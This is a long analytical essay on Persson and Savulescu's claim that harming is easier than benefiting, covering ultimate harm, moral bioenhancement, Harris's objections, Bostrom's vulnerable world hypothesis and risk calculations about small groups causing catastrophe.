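# Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu on why harming is easier than benefiting, and how small groups could cause ultimate harm

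## The argument and its terms

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are moral philosophers who argue that people can do great harm far more easily than they can do equal good, and that modern technology has made this long-standing imbalance dangerous to everyone. Persson has held a chair in practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg and is a research fellow at Oxford. Savulescu, a bioethicist, holds chairs in Singapore and Oxford. Their best-known conclusion is that humanity should look for biomedical ways to make itself more moral. That conclusion rests on claims about risk, which a reader can accept while preferring another remedy.

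Persson and Savulescu set out the argument in "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2008). Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), pointed out that the scientific progress they feared might also supply the means of making people more moral. John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), went through the article claim by claim and called the idea that harming is easier than benefiting "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu restated the argument in replies to both critics in 2011, answering Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. Their book *Unfit for the Future* followed in 2012. In their *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), they named catastrophic climate change, along with weapons of mass destruction, as a way humanity could ruin its future. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they used the same asymmetry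 between harming and benefiting to argue against the philosopher William MacAskill's optimism about the long-term future.

In the 2008 article, the people who might cause ultimate harm are mostly malevolent and have terrible weapons. The article also dealt with negligence, but Persson and Savulescu explained to Harris that they had concentrated on wickedness because they wanted to make a case for moral enhancement. By 2024, they see the danger as coming largely from ordinary people who favour themselves and those close to them, and who harm strangers as a means to an end, as a side effect or by mistake.

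### The five claims

The argument uses two technical terms. *Cognitive enhancement* means improving memory, reasoning or learning, by education or by biomedical means. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu were worried about drugs, implants and genetic changes, which Fenton calls "non-traditional" forms, rather than schooling. *Moral bioenhancement* means strengthening moral motives, chiefly altruism and a sense of justice, by drugs, genetic change or other biomedical means. Nicholas Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, quotes the book's description of the methods as "pharmacological and genetic methods, like genetic selection and engineering". The broader term *moral enhancement* also includes upbringing and education.

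Persson and Savulescu condensed the 2008 article into five claims, which Harris quotes in full. In plainer words they run:

1. Causing great harm is comparatively easy, much easier than conferring a benefit of the same size.
2. Scientific progress makes it more and more possible for small groups, or even single individuals, to do great harm to millions of people, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed that progress up.
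3. However tiny the fraction of people immoral enough to want to use such weapons, a population as large as Earth's is bound to contain some of them, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and is unlikely to become possible soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of ever more effective weapons likelier. Cognitive enhancement aggravates this, until someone finds effective means of moral enhancement and people apply them.

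The threat comes from claims 1 to 3 together. Claim 2 concerns the means to cause mass death, and claim 3 concerns the will. Claim 3 relies on the size of the world's population. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to commit mass murder, a world of eight billion would still have about eighty such people. They could kill millions only if they could get a suitable weapon, so the threat also depends on destructive power spreading to people without the resources of a state.

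Claim 1, that harming is easier than benefiting, gives a reason to doubt that the scientific progress that enables some people to kill millions will give everyone else an equal power to prevent the damage or make up for it. Persson and Savulescu used it this way in 2024 to explain why technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument that could do a comparable amount of good. In brief, they hold that harming is easier because anything that works well depends on many parts working together, and damage to one part can be enough to wreck it. If Harris were right to reject claim 1, the argument would lose this support, but the worry about mass murderers would survive in a weaker form, because some people would still be able and willing to kill millions.

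Claim 3 has an exception, since extensive moral enhancement would remove the danger, but claim 4 rules it out for now because nobody can yet provide such enhancement. Persson and Savulescu mention two other solutions, drastically reducing the human population and mass genetic screening and selection, but dismiss both because they see no morally acceptable way of doing either effectively enough. Their list leaves out the more familiar approach of controlling the weapons through policing, inspection or secure laboratories, and a critic will want to know why that would not be enough. They told Harris that they regard moral enhancement as necessary but not sufficient for removing the danger, since incompetent and negligent people would remain dangerous however good their motives.

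The words "in one respect" severely limit claim 5, the conclusion. A medicine that damages the liver is in one respect for the worse, but it may still be well worth taking. The 2008 article left open whether scientific progress is for the better overall. Harris nonetheless took Persson and Savulescu to think that science is for the worse overall. They protested, though by then they had also begun to defend a stronger claim about the decades since nuclear weapons arrived.

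Harris disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about what moral enhancement is. He thinks it must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because prejudice usually rests on false beliefs that education and better reasoning can correct. On that view, cognitive enhancement would provide much of the remedy for the danger it speeds up, and claims 4 and 5 would lose most of their force. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, and more knowledge does not obviously help someone whose motivation is weak. They grant that correcting false beliefs works against racism up to a point, but doubt that it can remove every xenophobic reaction.

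### A moral psychology for small societies

Persson and Savulescu support their pessimism about ordinary moral improvement with the hypothesis that human moral psychology evolved as an adaptation to life in small societies. For nearly all of their history, humans lived in groups where everybody knew everybody else, with simple tools that affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) describes the evolutionary function of morality as raising the fitness of small cooperative groups that competed for resources. On this account, people care most about what will soon happen to themselves, their families and their friends. They respond more strongly to a concrete individual than to a statistic, and they cannot match their sympathy to the suffering of large numbers. They are more reluctant to harm than eager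 to help, but this reluctance also weakens outside their own group. These motives suited people who could not affect anyone far away, but are much less suited to a population whose technology reaches around the globe and far into the future.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think that this picture makes human nature too rigid. They propose that people become hostile to outsiders when their surroundings contain signs of threat from other groups, and they compare this to a water flea that grows armour only if it detects the chemical traces of a predator. They argue that people become more inclusive in safe and prosperous societies, so improving social conditions is a more promising approach than drugs. Persson and Savulescu accept much of this but answer that it explains only a small part of the problem. Even without threats from outsiders, parents favour their own children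 and people care too little about the distant future.

Persson and Savulescu also deny holding that evolution has fixed the limits of human sympathy. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), they allow that reasoning and imagination can widen it. But they insist that whatever moral progress people have made in the past 2,500 years is nowhere near the technological progress of the same period. They point out that a modern reader can still learn important things about morality from the Buddha or from Plato's Socrates, while the physics and chemistry of those times are hopelessly obsolete. The example is suggestive, but it compares what the best teachers taught, and they need to compare how ordinary people behave. They try to do this by pointing to the genocides that seemingly civilised societies committed in the twentieth century.

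The hypothesis is probably less important to the argument than its prominence suggests. The origin of a disposition does not settle whether it is undesirable or whether anyone can change it, and *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* identifies these as the questions that ultimately matter in moral debates. The typical psychology of the species also does not explain the rare person who wants to kill millions, who is the subject of claim 3. The hypothesis is more relevant to everyone else. If it is right, it helps explain why decent people neglect slow and distant dangers such as climate change, and why 2,500 years of moral teaching have not changed this.

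### Ultimate harm, extinction and existential catastrophe

The five claims concern great harm to millions of people, not the end of life on Earth. Persson and Savulescu later introduced the term *ultimate harm* for an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. By a worthwhile life they mean one that is at least better than non-existence. This gave them more to prove, since a terrorist who could kill ten million people might still be unable to cause ultimate harm.

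Persson and Savulescu have not described ultimate harm consistently. In the reply to Harris, they write of a power "to destroy life on Earth" and of a superpower that could exterminate all sentient life with its nuclear weapons, but they define ultimate harm in terms of worthwhile life. An event that killed every living thing would end worthwhile life, but worthwhile life could also end while bacteria, or people whose lives were not worth living, survived.

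The difference affects what counts as evidence, because a danger that could end worthwhile life may be far from able to destroy all life. The clearest example is climate change, which Agar notes is the most prominent instrument of ultimate harm in the book's discussion of moral bioenhancement. A ruined climate could conceivably make human lives miserable forever, but it is much harder to imagine it sterilising the planet. The version about worthwhile life has the better claim to be the official one, since Persson and Savulescu give it when they define the term.

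Ultimate harm also differs from two neighbouring ideas. Human extinction is the death of every human being. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, which covers extinction but also, for example, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The three ideas come apart in imagined cases:

| Case | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Ultimate harm? |
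| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans die out, but flourishing animals remain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone lives on in permanent misery | No | Yes | Yes, provided no animals have worthwhile lives either |
| Life on Earth ends, but people survive elsewhere | No | Not if the survivors keep humanity's prospects alive | Yes, provided worthwhile life can never return to Earth |

The verdict on the flourishing animals follows from the definition, which covers worthwhile life of any kind. Persson and Savulescu hold that animals count morally. They also share MacAskill's fairly pessimistic assessment of the lives animals actually lead. But ultimate harm requires worthwhile life to be *impossible*, so a few contented herds of elephants would be enough to rule it out, even if animals' lives were poor on average. On a strict reading, a plague that killed every human and spared the other species might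 therefore fall short of ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu can hardly want that result, and they do not always write as if they accepted it. In the 2024 paper they restrict themselves to human beings for simplicity, and then describe the end of civilisation as ruling out worthwhile life for the rest of the future.

Permanent misery would be an ultimate harm even if nobody died early, which would not be so if the definition required the destruction of all life. Persson and Savulescu also imagine a war that kills billions and leaves the survivors with lives "barely worth living". Because those lives are still worth living, the war would not be an ultimate harm, though it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could never recover. An ultimate harm need not be the worst possible harm. A painless end to all life and an eternity of suffering both meet the definition, yet Persson and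 Savulescu think it would be better for all human life to end painlessly than for certain catastrophic futures to unfold.

The definition of ultimate harm covers only life "on this planet". If people survived on other worlds, lived well and grew in number, humanity might lose very little of its long-term future, even though Earth had fully suffered ultimate harm. The restriction makes no practical difference while everybody lives on Earth, but it matters in arguments about the very long run, where MacAskill considers populations spread across the cosmos. In their reply to him, Persson and Savulescu drop the restriction and ask whether future existence will be better than non-existence, wherever people live.

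## Why harming is said to be easier than benefiting

Harris attacked the first of the five claims hardest, that causing great harm is much easier than conferring an equal benefit. Persson and Savulescu answered him with three arguments. The opportunity argument is that people could kill on almost any day but seldom get a chance to save a life. The complexity argument is that a life depends on many conditions, and losing just one can end it. The credit argument is that a killer takes away the victim's whole future, whereas a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that future depends on. The three are easy to confuse because killing and saving are examples of each, but the credit argument is much weaker than the opportunity argument.

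### Opportunities to kill and to save

The 2008 article's example was the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people in a couple of minutes with two semiautomatic handguns. According to the article, it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". Someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save more people just as quickly. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on Flight 253 as it came in to land at Detroit with 290 people on board. Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director, jumped on the man and, with the cabin crew, dragged him to the front of the plane. He probably saved everyone on board, about nine times as many people as Cho killed. Harris also imagines 32 children queuing for polio vaccine on sugar lumps, which would take about as long as the shooting did if the years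 spent developing both the vaccine and the handgun are left out.

The words "almost never possible" can be read as a claim about speed or about how often the chance arises. These examples refute the claim about speed but do much less damage to the one about frequency, which is the reading Persson and Savulescu chose in their reply. Most of their readers, they say, have access to a car and live in a densely populated area, so on any drive they could kill a number of people by ploughing into a crowd. Very few could save that many people on the same day, and most will never be able to. A rescuer has to be in a position to remove a threat that many people already face, while a driver who wants to kill needs only a car and a crowd. In 2024 Persson and Savulescu added that a person can stop a bomber only if someone else attempts a bombing.

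Harming is "easy" here in the sense that people have the means to do it, even if they are unlikely to use them. Nearly every driver would find ploughing into a crowd unthinkable. In a footnote to the 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu admit that they do not settle whether means of killing must be accessible to most people most of the time, or only to some people some of the time. The car example supports the broader version. The worry about weapons of mass destruction requires only that a few people are sometimes able to do harm, but the harm must be too great for anyone to match with good. The car example does not establish that, since ploughing into a crowd kills dozens at most.

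### Aid donations and smallpox

Chances to stop a terrorist on a plane are rare, but poverty and disease threaten people every day, so chances to save lives may be common. Harris points out that legislators can save thousands or even millions of people by taking a few minutes to vote money for famine relief. Persson and Savulescu strengthen the objection by granting that most people in affluent countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. Even a tenth of that, 135 lives, would exceed the "two-digit number of people" that they think most of us could kill single-handedly.

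Persson and Savulescu reply that donors can do so much good only because of special circumstances. The world is hugely unequal, and many other people have already built the agencies that turn money into saved lives, so the donor cannot claim all the credit. They also think the comparison is unfair. Pilots, doctors and chefs are in a position to kill hundreds of people, but laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. A fair comparison would imagine a world without such safeguards, in which "harm agencies" sold cheap ways of killing as efficiently as aid agencies now sell ways of saving lives.

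Killing probably would be far easier than saving in that world. But the threat to humanity depends on what people can do in the actual world, where aid agencies exist and the police break up anything resembling a harm agency. If institutions can make saving easier and killing harder, the balance between them depends partly on policy. The reply is more convincing as an explanation of why societies need these safeguards at all. Persson and Savulescu suggest that, because killing is so easy, moral codes everywhere forbid killing members of one's own group much more strongly than they require helping them.

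Smallpox is a harder case for them. Harris quotes estimates that the disease killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century, and argues that a permanent preventive measure will probably save at least as many lives as the disease had taken, because it prevents deaths every year. Persson and Savulescu answer that the World Health Organization's eradication programme took from 1967 to 1977 and had to cover every country, however badly run. On what they call a generous estimate, it took those ten years to save 300 million lives, whereas a coordinated release of a modified virus in every major airport would kill at least as many people much faster. They also argue that spreading smallpox requires less knowledge than protecting people from it, which had to wait for medical research to produce a vaccine. They cite colonial settlers who handed out infected blankets.

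Their estimate understates the programme's benefit because it counts only roughly one century's worth of deaths, while eradication goes on saving lives for as long as the disease stays away. Their imagined attack also starts with the virus already out of the Russian or American stores, and getting it out may be the hardest step. Harris therefore seems to be right that a benefit can be as large as the harm it prevents, although Persson and Savulescu are right that this benefit took far more work.

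Persson and Savulescu have a further reply that does not depend on the details of smallpox. Even if protecting people from smallpox were exactly as easy as infecting them, it would follow only that saving people from smallpox is as easy as killing them *with smallpox*. A killer could still use Ebola or a nuclear bomb, and immunity to smallpox protects against neither. Preventing mass death therefore requires blocking every method of causing it, because an attacker needs only one that works.

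### The house of cards

Persson and Savulescu argue that there are so many ways to cause harm because living things are complex. They compare a person's life to a house of cards, which can collapse when a single card is pulled out and stays up only if "all or most of the cards" are left in place. An organism needs a beating heart, oxygen, water, a tolerable temperature and many other things, and a killer can take away any one of them.

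An example with invented numbers shows roughly how strong the effect can be. Suppose a machine needs all of its 100 parts, and each part works with probability 0.999, independently of the rest. The machine then works with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so it fails almost one time in ten even though each part fails only one time in a thousand.

If every part has one independent spare, the chance that a part and its spare both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The machine's chance of failure then falls from about one in ten to about one in ten thousand. Living things and societies are more like a machine with spares than a house of cards. People have two kidneys, wounds heal, and a city that loses one bakery still has food. The words "or most" in the comparison already allow for some redundancy of this kind.

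Spares give much less protection against someone who intends harm. If two of the machine's 200 components fail at random, the chance that they are a part and its own spare is only 1 in 199. An attacker who knows the design can pick such a pair and stop the machine with certainty, or look for a single event, such as a fire, that would destroy both. The complexity argument is therefore stronger when an attacker can choose the weakest part than when the damage is random and the system has plenty of reserves.

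In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) give the argument a somewhat different form. They distinguish how much harm people can cause from how many ways there are to cause a harm of a given size, and they explain the number of ways by comparing damage with *improvement*. Removing any necessary condition stops a working system, but an improvement has to fit in with all or most of the conditions already there, and few changes do. An arbitrary interference is therefore much more likely to do damage than to help. They link this to entropy, the tendency of order to decay. The link is loose, since organisms use energy to repair themselves and may stay in good order for decades, but the point about arbitrary changes does not depend on it.

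Persson and Savulescu say in their book that anyone who wants to improve a working system has to find a condition that fits with all the others. In a 2014 review of the book, Laura Crompton applied this reasoning to their own remedy. She argued that a drug meant to improve human morality would interfere with such a system and could damage it as easily as improve it.

The house of cards makes benefiting look harder than it often is, because it compares removing one card with holding up the whole house, which no rescuer has to do. A surgeon who closes a severed artery doesn't also have to keep the patient's lungs and liver working. Removing a card should instead be compared with catching one that is about to fall, which saves the whole house if the rest of it is sound. The complexity argument shows that there are many ways to do harm and few ways to improve what already works, but not that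 a rescue achieves less than a killing.

### Why refraining from harm is not a benefit

The first claim seems easy to refute. Not killing people is even easier than killing them, so if not killing someone counted as benefiting them, benefiting would be easier than harming.

Persson and Savulescu deny that refraining from harming somebody counts as benefiting them. They define benefiting somebody as making that person better off than they would have been without the action, and harming as making them worse off. A driver who passes a pedestrian without swerving into her does not benefit her, because she is no better off than if he had stayed at home.

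Persson and Savulescu also argue from the *act-omission doctrine*, the view that doing harm is morally worse than failing to confer a benefit. If omitting to harm were a benefit, anyone who did harm would thereby fail to confer a benefit. The doctrine would then imply that harming can be worse than harming, which is absurd. They think that, whether or not the doctrine is true, nobody should define the words in a way that makes it contradict itself. A defender of the doctrine could avoid this result by restricting it to other kinds of benefit, but the definition is enough to answer the quick refutation without this argument.

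Harris made the complaint more personal, charging that the first claim depends on a distinction between acts and omissions that Savulescu, at least, surely rejects. Persson and Savulescu reply that they are not committed to the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In 2017 they favoured rejecting it, on the ground that affluent people should feel far more responsible for the suffering they fail to relieve. Rejecting the doctrine is compatible with holding that harming is easier than benefiting. Someone who lets a stranger drown may be as bad as someone who pushes him in, even if people get far more chances to push than to rescue.

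The dispute also does not affect Harris's best examples. Schuringa grabbed a man with a bomb, which was an act rather than an omission. It probably left 290 people better off than they would have been without it, so it counts as a benefit on Persson and Savulescu's own definition.

### How much credit a rescuer deserves

The credit argument is meant to work even if saving lives were as easy as killing. A person's survival depends on countless conditions. Persson and Savulescu argue that removing one of them is enough to deprive her of her whole future, so whoever does it causes a harm equal to all the good that future would have held. Someone who saves her at the same moment supplies only one condition, which is not enough to give her that future. They conclude that saving her benefits her less than killing her would have harmed her.

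This conclusion does not follow from their definition of benefiting. Suppose a woman will enjoy 40 more good years if nobody interferes. A man who kills her today makes her worse off by 40 years. Suppose instead that she is drowning and will die unless a passer-by pulls her out. If the rescue gives her the same 40 years, it benefits her as much as the killing would have harmed her.

Neither the rescue nor the killing is sufficient by itself for the gain or loss of 40 years. To live that long after being rescued, she will also need food, medicine and luck, and the murderer takes 40 years from her only if she would have had all of these. If she would have died of a stroke tomorrow, he takes one day from her.

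Credit can also mean a share of the praise. The argument is stronger in this sense, but blame would have to be divided in the same way as credit. If a lifeguard, an ambulance driver and a surgeon were each indispensable to giving a woman 40 more years of life, the comparative definition implies that each benefited her by 40 years. That adds up to 120 years of benefit, so it is natural to want to divide the credit. Harm can also depend on several people. Cho could not have shot 32 people without the firms that made and sold his guns, and a driver who ploughs into a crowd relies on the people who built the car.

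In 2024 Persson and Savulescu offered a better reason for thinking that the harm is larger. They argued that a killing removes good things forever with no further effort, while a saved life needs constant upkeep to stay good. They are right about the effort, but this does not make the woman's loss any larger. She was never going to live forever, so being dead in a hundred years deprives her of nothing she would otherwise have had.

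Both the 2011 and the 2024 versions assume that life is worth living. Persson and Savulescu say that when someone's life is worse than non-existence, the asymmetry is reversed, so that killing him would benefit him more than saving him would harm him. This, they say, is why euthanasia can be a benefit.

### The doomsday machine

In Harris's sharpest example, a mad or bad individual can destroy the world instantly with a doomsday machine, but "a good consequentialist can save the world as quickly by killing him" just beforehand. Persson and Savulescu accept this but deny that the rescuer does as much good as the destroyer would have done harm. They argue that the destroyer would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, while the rescuer does not guarantee that it will continue, because another madman may try tomorrow or an asteroid may strike. They conclude that people can cause ultimate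 harm but nobody can provide an "ultimate benefit", which would mean ensuring that there is worthwhile life forever. In support, they cite Harris's own statement that "There is no such thing as *ensuring* safety", although he wrote it to argue that moral enhancement could not guarantee safety either.

The asteroid and tomorrow's madman should be counted on both sides of the comparison, because they would also have threatened the future that the destroyer takes away. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a constant 1% risk of ruin every year. Its expected future, meaning the average length of its possible futures weighted by their probabilities, is then 1 divided by 0.01, or about 100 years. The table shows how various actions change that figure.

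| Action | Expected future without the action | With the action | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destroying the world now | 100 years | 0 | −100 years |
| Stopping an attack that was certain to destroy it now | 0 | 100 years | +100 years |
| Stopping an attack that had a 10% chance of destroying it now | 90 years | 100 years | +10 years |
| Removing all risk for one ordinary year | 100 years | 101 years | +1 year |
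| Halving the yearly risk permanently | 100 years | 200 years | +100 years |

As Harris thought, destroying the world does as much harm as saving it from certain destruction does good. The result does not depend on the figure of 1%. If the future would otherwise last a million years, the destroyer takes away as many years as the rescuer preserves.

The table also suggests that an ultimate benefit is the wrong thing to weigh against ultimate harm. A guarantee of worthwhile life forever would be worth infinitely many years, whereas the destroyer removes only 100. Someone could do as much good as the destroyer does harm by permanently halving the yearly risk, which would be hard but much less demanding than ensuring safety forever. Persson and Savulescu have found a real difference in what people can guarantee, but not in the size of the good or harm they can do, since someone with a doomsday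 machine can ensure ruin and nobody can ensure survival.

They could answer that the table confirms their point about opportunity. Certain and immediate attacks on the world are extremely rare, and very few people will ever be able to stop one. In an ordinary year, a person who somehow removed every risk would add one year to the expected future, while a person with a doomsday machine could take away 100. So the largest harm a person can do may be a hundred times the largest benefit, even though each rescue is worth as much as the destruction it prevents. This is also the most charitable way to read the 2017 statement that people can generally kill more individuals than they can save. Carter and Gordon similarly say in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that irreversible devastation is much easier to cause than any good that could offset it. They call this relatively uncontroversial, although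 they also list Harris's smallpox and polio examples among the notable criticisms.

Persson and Savulescu could therefore give up the claim about the size of a rescue without weakening their case much. They would still have an argument about repetition, which does not depend on credit. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attacks, their chance of stopping all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Stopping an attack may do as much good as a single successful attack would do harm, but the defenders have to succeed every time. How worrying this is depends on how many people will be able and willing to attack.

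## How small groups could come to threaten everyone

For nearly all of history, nobody could have destroyed the world. Persson and Savulescu think a few states gained this power with nuclear weapons around the middle of the twentieth century. They expect "many more people, perhaps millions" to gain it this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

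Persson and Savulescu have grown more confident over time that individuals or small groups could threaten everyone. In 2008 they thought that "a single satanic character" might not yet be able to wipe out all life on Earth, but might soon be able to. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, quotes the passage in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they wrote that a "rogue psychopath, ideologue or fanatic" could easily acquire the power to destroy humanity. In 2017 they thought that one person could make a biological weapon of mass destruction. They considered a nuclear bomb still comparatively difficult to make, though they thought a well-organised terrorist group might soon manage it.

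The figure of "perhaps millions" is a guess. Persson and Savulescu cite the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century* for the general worry, but they do not estimate how many people have the skill, equipment or money that any particular weapon requires. In the 2011 reply they list nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism without explaining how any of them could destroy life on Earth. They expect destructive power to spread because anyone can read a dangerous result once scientists put it online. But reading about an experiment is much easier than repeating it, so the number of readers is a poor guide to the number of possible attackers.

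### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because the materials are hard to produce. Nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky they were so hard to make. He imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials such as glass and metal. Governments could not have confiscated all of these materials, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other scientists would have rediscovered it. In his more optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

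Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

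Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" corresponds to Persson and Savulescu's claim that a huge population is bound to contain some people who would use weapons of mass destruction. But he treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also looks to policing and global governance for a remedy, whereas they want to change people's motives.

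### A million people with a tiny chance each

Persson and Savulescu give no figures for their argument about population, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a million people have the means to end the world, and each independently has a one in 100 million chance of using them successfully in any given year. The risk is then about 1% a year. The chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that someone ends the world within the century is about 63%.

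| People with the means | Each person's yearly chance | Risk over a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% |

Cutting each person's chance by 90% lowers the century's risk from 63% to about 10%. Keeping the means away from 90% of the people who would otherwise have them lowers it by the same amount. The arithmetic is therefore no more a reason to improve people's motives than to control weapons.

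The yearly chance of one in 100 million is the chance that a person tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If one person in 100,000 tries each year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a million people will make about ten attempts to end the world every year, which would be hard to overlook. A single attempt per decade would need a 10% chance of success to produce the same yearly risk of 1%. Anyone who defends a figure that high therefore has to believe that attempts will be common or quite likely to work.

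It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. One attack may inspire others, or frighten governments into stopping the next. More importantly, everyone's chance of success depends on whether a small group can end the world at all, which is unknown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no small group can, and a 50% chance that each person is twice as likely to succeed as in the original example. Each person's average chance is the same as before, but the risk over the century falls from 63% to 43%, because half the time there is no danger however many people try.

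The example also assumes that people's motives stay constant. Bailey objects that they have improved without biomedical help, citing a fortyfold fall in England's murder rate since 1300. In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has become rarer but think that more powerful weapons counteract this. If each person became forty times less likely to attack while forty times as many people acquired the means, the risk would stay the same. They add that weapons of mass destruction weaken an inhibition against killing, because people who kill from a distance do not have to see blood. Hardly any murderers want to destroy the world, so murder rates are weak evidence about people who do.

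### From mass killing to ultimate harm

The least secure part of the argument is the calculation's assumption that a successful attack would end the world. Persson and Savulescu's imagined release of smallpox would kill at least 300 million people, just under 4% of a world population of eight billion. They also imagine a terrorist attacking twenty megacities in turn. Even if each city had 20 million inhabitants and all of them died, 95% of humanity would still be alive. After either attack, the survivors and their descendants could still have lives worth living.

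Both also fall short of Bostrom's much lower threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he thinks disasters of this size could already justify drastic changes in policing and government.

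An engineered disease comes closer to causing ultimate harm. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu warned of one that could "wipe out all or most of humanity", but killing most people is very different from killing everyone. If one person in a thousand survived, eight million people would remain, and they might eventually rebuild. Even human extinction would not be ultimate harm in the strict sense if flourishing animals remained.

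The remaining examples are a superpower's nuclear arsenal, which Persson and Savulescu think could exterminate all sentient life, and Harris's doomsday machine. Because the arsenal belongs to a state and the machine is imaginary, none of their examples shows a small group causing ultimate harm with its own weapons. Their original five claims are easier to defend, since they concern great harm to millions of people, which a small group might well be able to cause.

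A small group might also do far more damage than its own weapons could. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ways terrorists could threaten humanity's survival or flourishing. They could attack humanity directly, weaken its protection against another danger, or cause harm that works through larger systems. For example, a group that provoked a war between nuclear states would not need nuclear weapons of its own. Such indirect harm is probably the best way to fill the gap in Persson and Savulescu's argument, but the group's success would then depend on how other people react. According to an article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, all three routes require rare circumstances to coincide, and Kallenborn and Ackerman find that terrorists' ambition to cause such harm has so far vastly exceeded their ability.

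A few people have wanted to destroy humanity. In the 1970s a Chicago group called RISE wanted to do so and then repopulate the Earth with a small number of environmentally conscious revolutionaries. Its members hardly wanted ultimate harm, since they planned to survive and have descendants. Someone who believes that life is mostly suffering, and that ending all of it would be a mercy, is more likely to want ultimate harm. Such a person would have to aim to kill every human being, and perhaps every animal. Far fewer people are therefore likely to want ultimate harm than to want to kill on a huge scale, although someone with a lesser aim could still cause it by miscalculation.

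### Mistakes and defences

Harris also raises miscalculation, objecting that Persson and Savulescu write almost exclusively about wickedness when accidents and negligence can also do enormous harm, as at Chernobyl. He repeats Rees's remark that a global village will have its "global village idiots", and that just one could be too many. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, similarly argues that a dangerous technology leads to catastrophe only when someone misuses it through "error or terror".

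The objection matters because better motives would not prevent every mistake. Suppose that each of the million people in the example has one chance in 100 million a year of ending the world on purpose, and the same chance of doing it by accident. The risk that one of them ends the world within a century is then about 86%. A treatment that removed all malice would lower that risk only to 63%.

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient. That is fair, but the same is true of competence, since the accidents would have to stop as well. They could have added that some negligence comes from not caring enough. In 2017 they allowed that strengthening conscientiousness might count as moral enhancement in a wider sense, and a more conscientious technician would presumably take fewer risks with a dangerous virus. Conscientiousness would help much less if the technician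 had misunderstood the danger.

Harris also expects science to supply defences. Faster research might, for instance, produce a vaccine before an engineered disease had spread, or an antidote to some other weapon. In the example with a million people, a defence that stopped nine out of ten attacks would lower the century's risk to about 10%, just as a 90% fall in each person's willingness to attack would. Persson and Savulescu answer that scientists can work on defences and moral bioenhancement at the same time. They also doubt that defences can block every weapon.

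Computer security is a partial test of whether defence keeps pace with attack, since AI now helps people find software flaws that attackers could exploit and defenders could repair. The number of recorded flaws has been rising, although attackers exploit only a small share of them. Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it, while an attacker can look for a system that still lacks it.

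A count of software flaws does not measure ultimate harm. Experts may have found many of the flaws, so the count does not establish that attackers need less skill than before. It also does not show whether AI could help a novice make a biological weapon.

### How many people a remedy must reach

If one attacker is enough, a remedy that misses even one person may fail, because that person could be the attacker. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. Harris pointed out that even compulsory enhancement would not eliminate the risk, as they hoped, because it would at best reduce malevolence, and by their own account a very few malevolent people are enough to cause ultimate harm.

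A reduction could still help a great deal. If enhancement made each person a tenth as likely to attack, the risk in the example would take about a thousand years to reach 63%, instead of a hundred. People would have much longer to find a better solution, but humanity would not be safe for the "many centuries" that Persson and Savulescu hope for.

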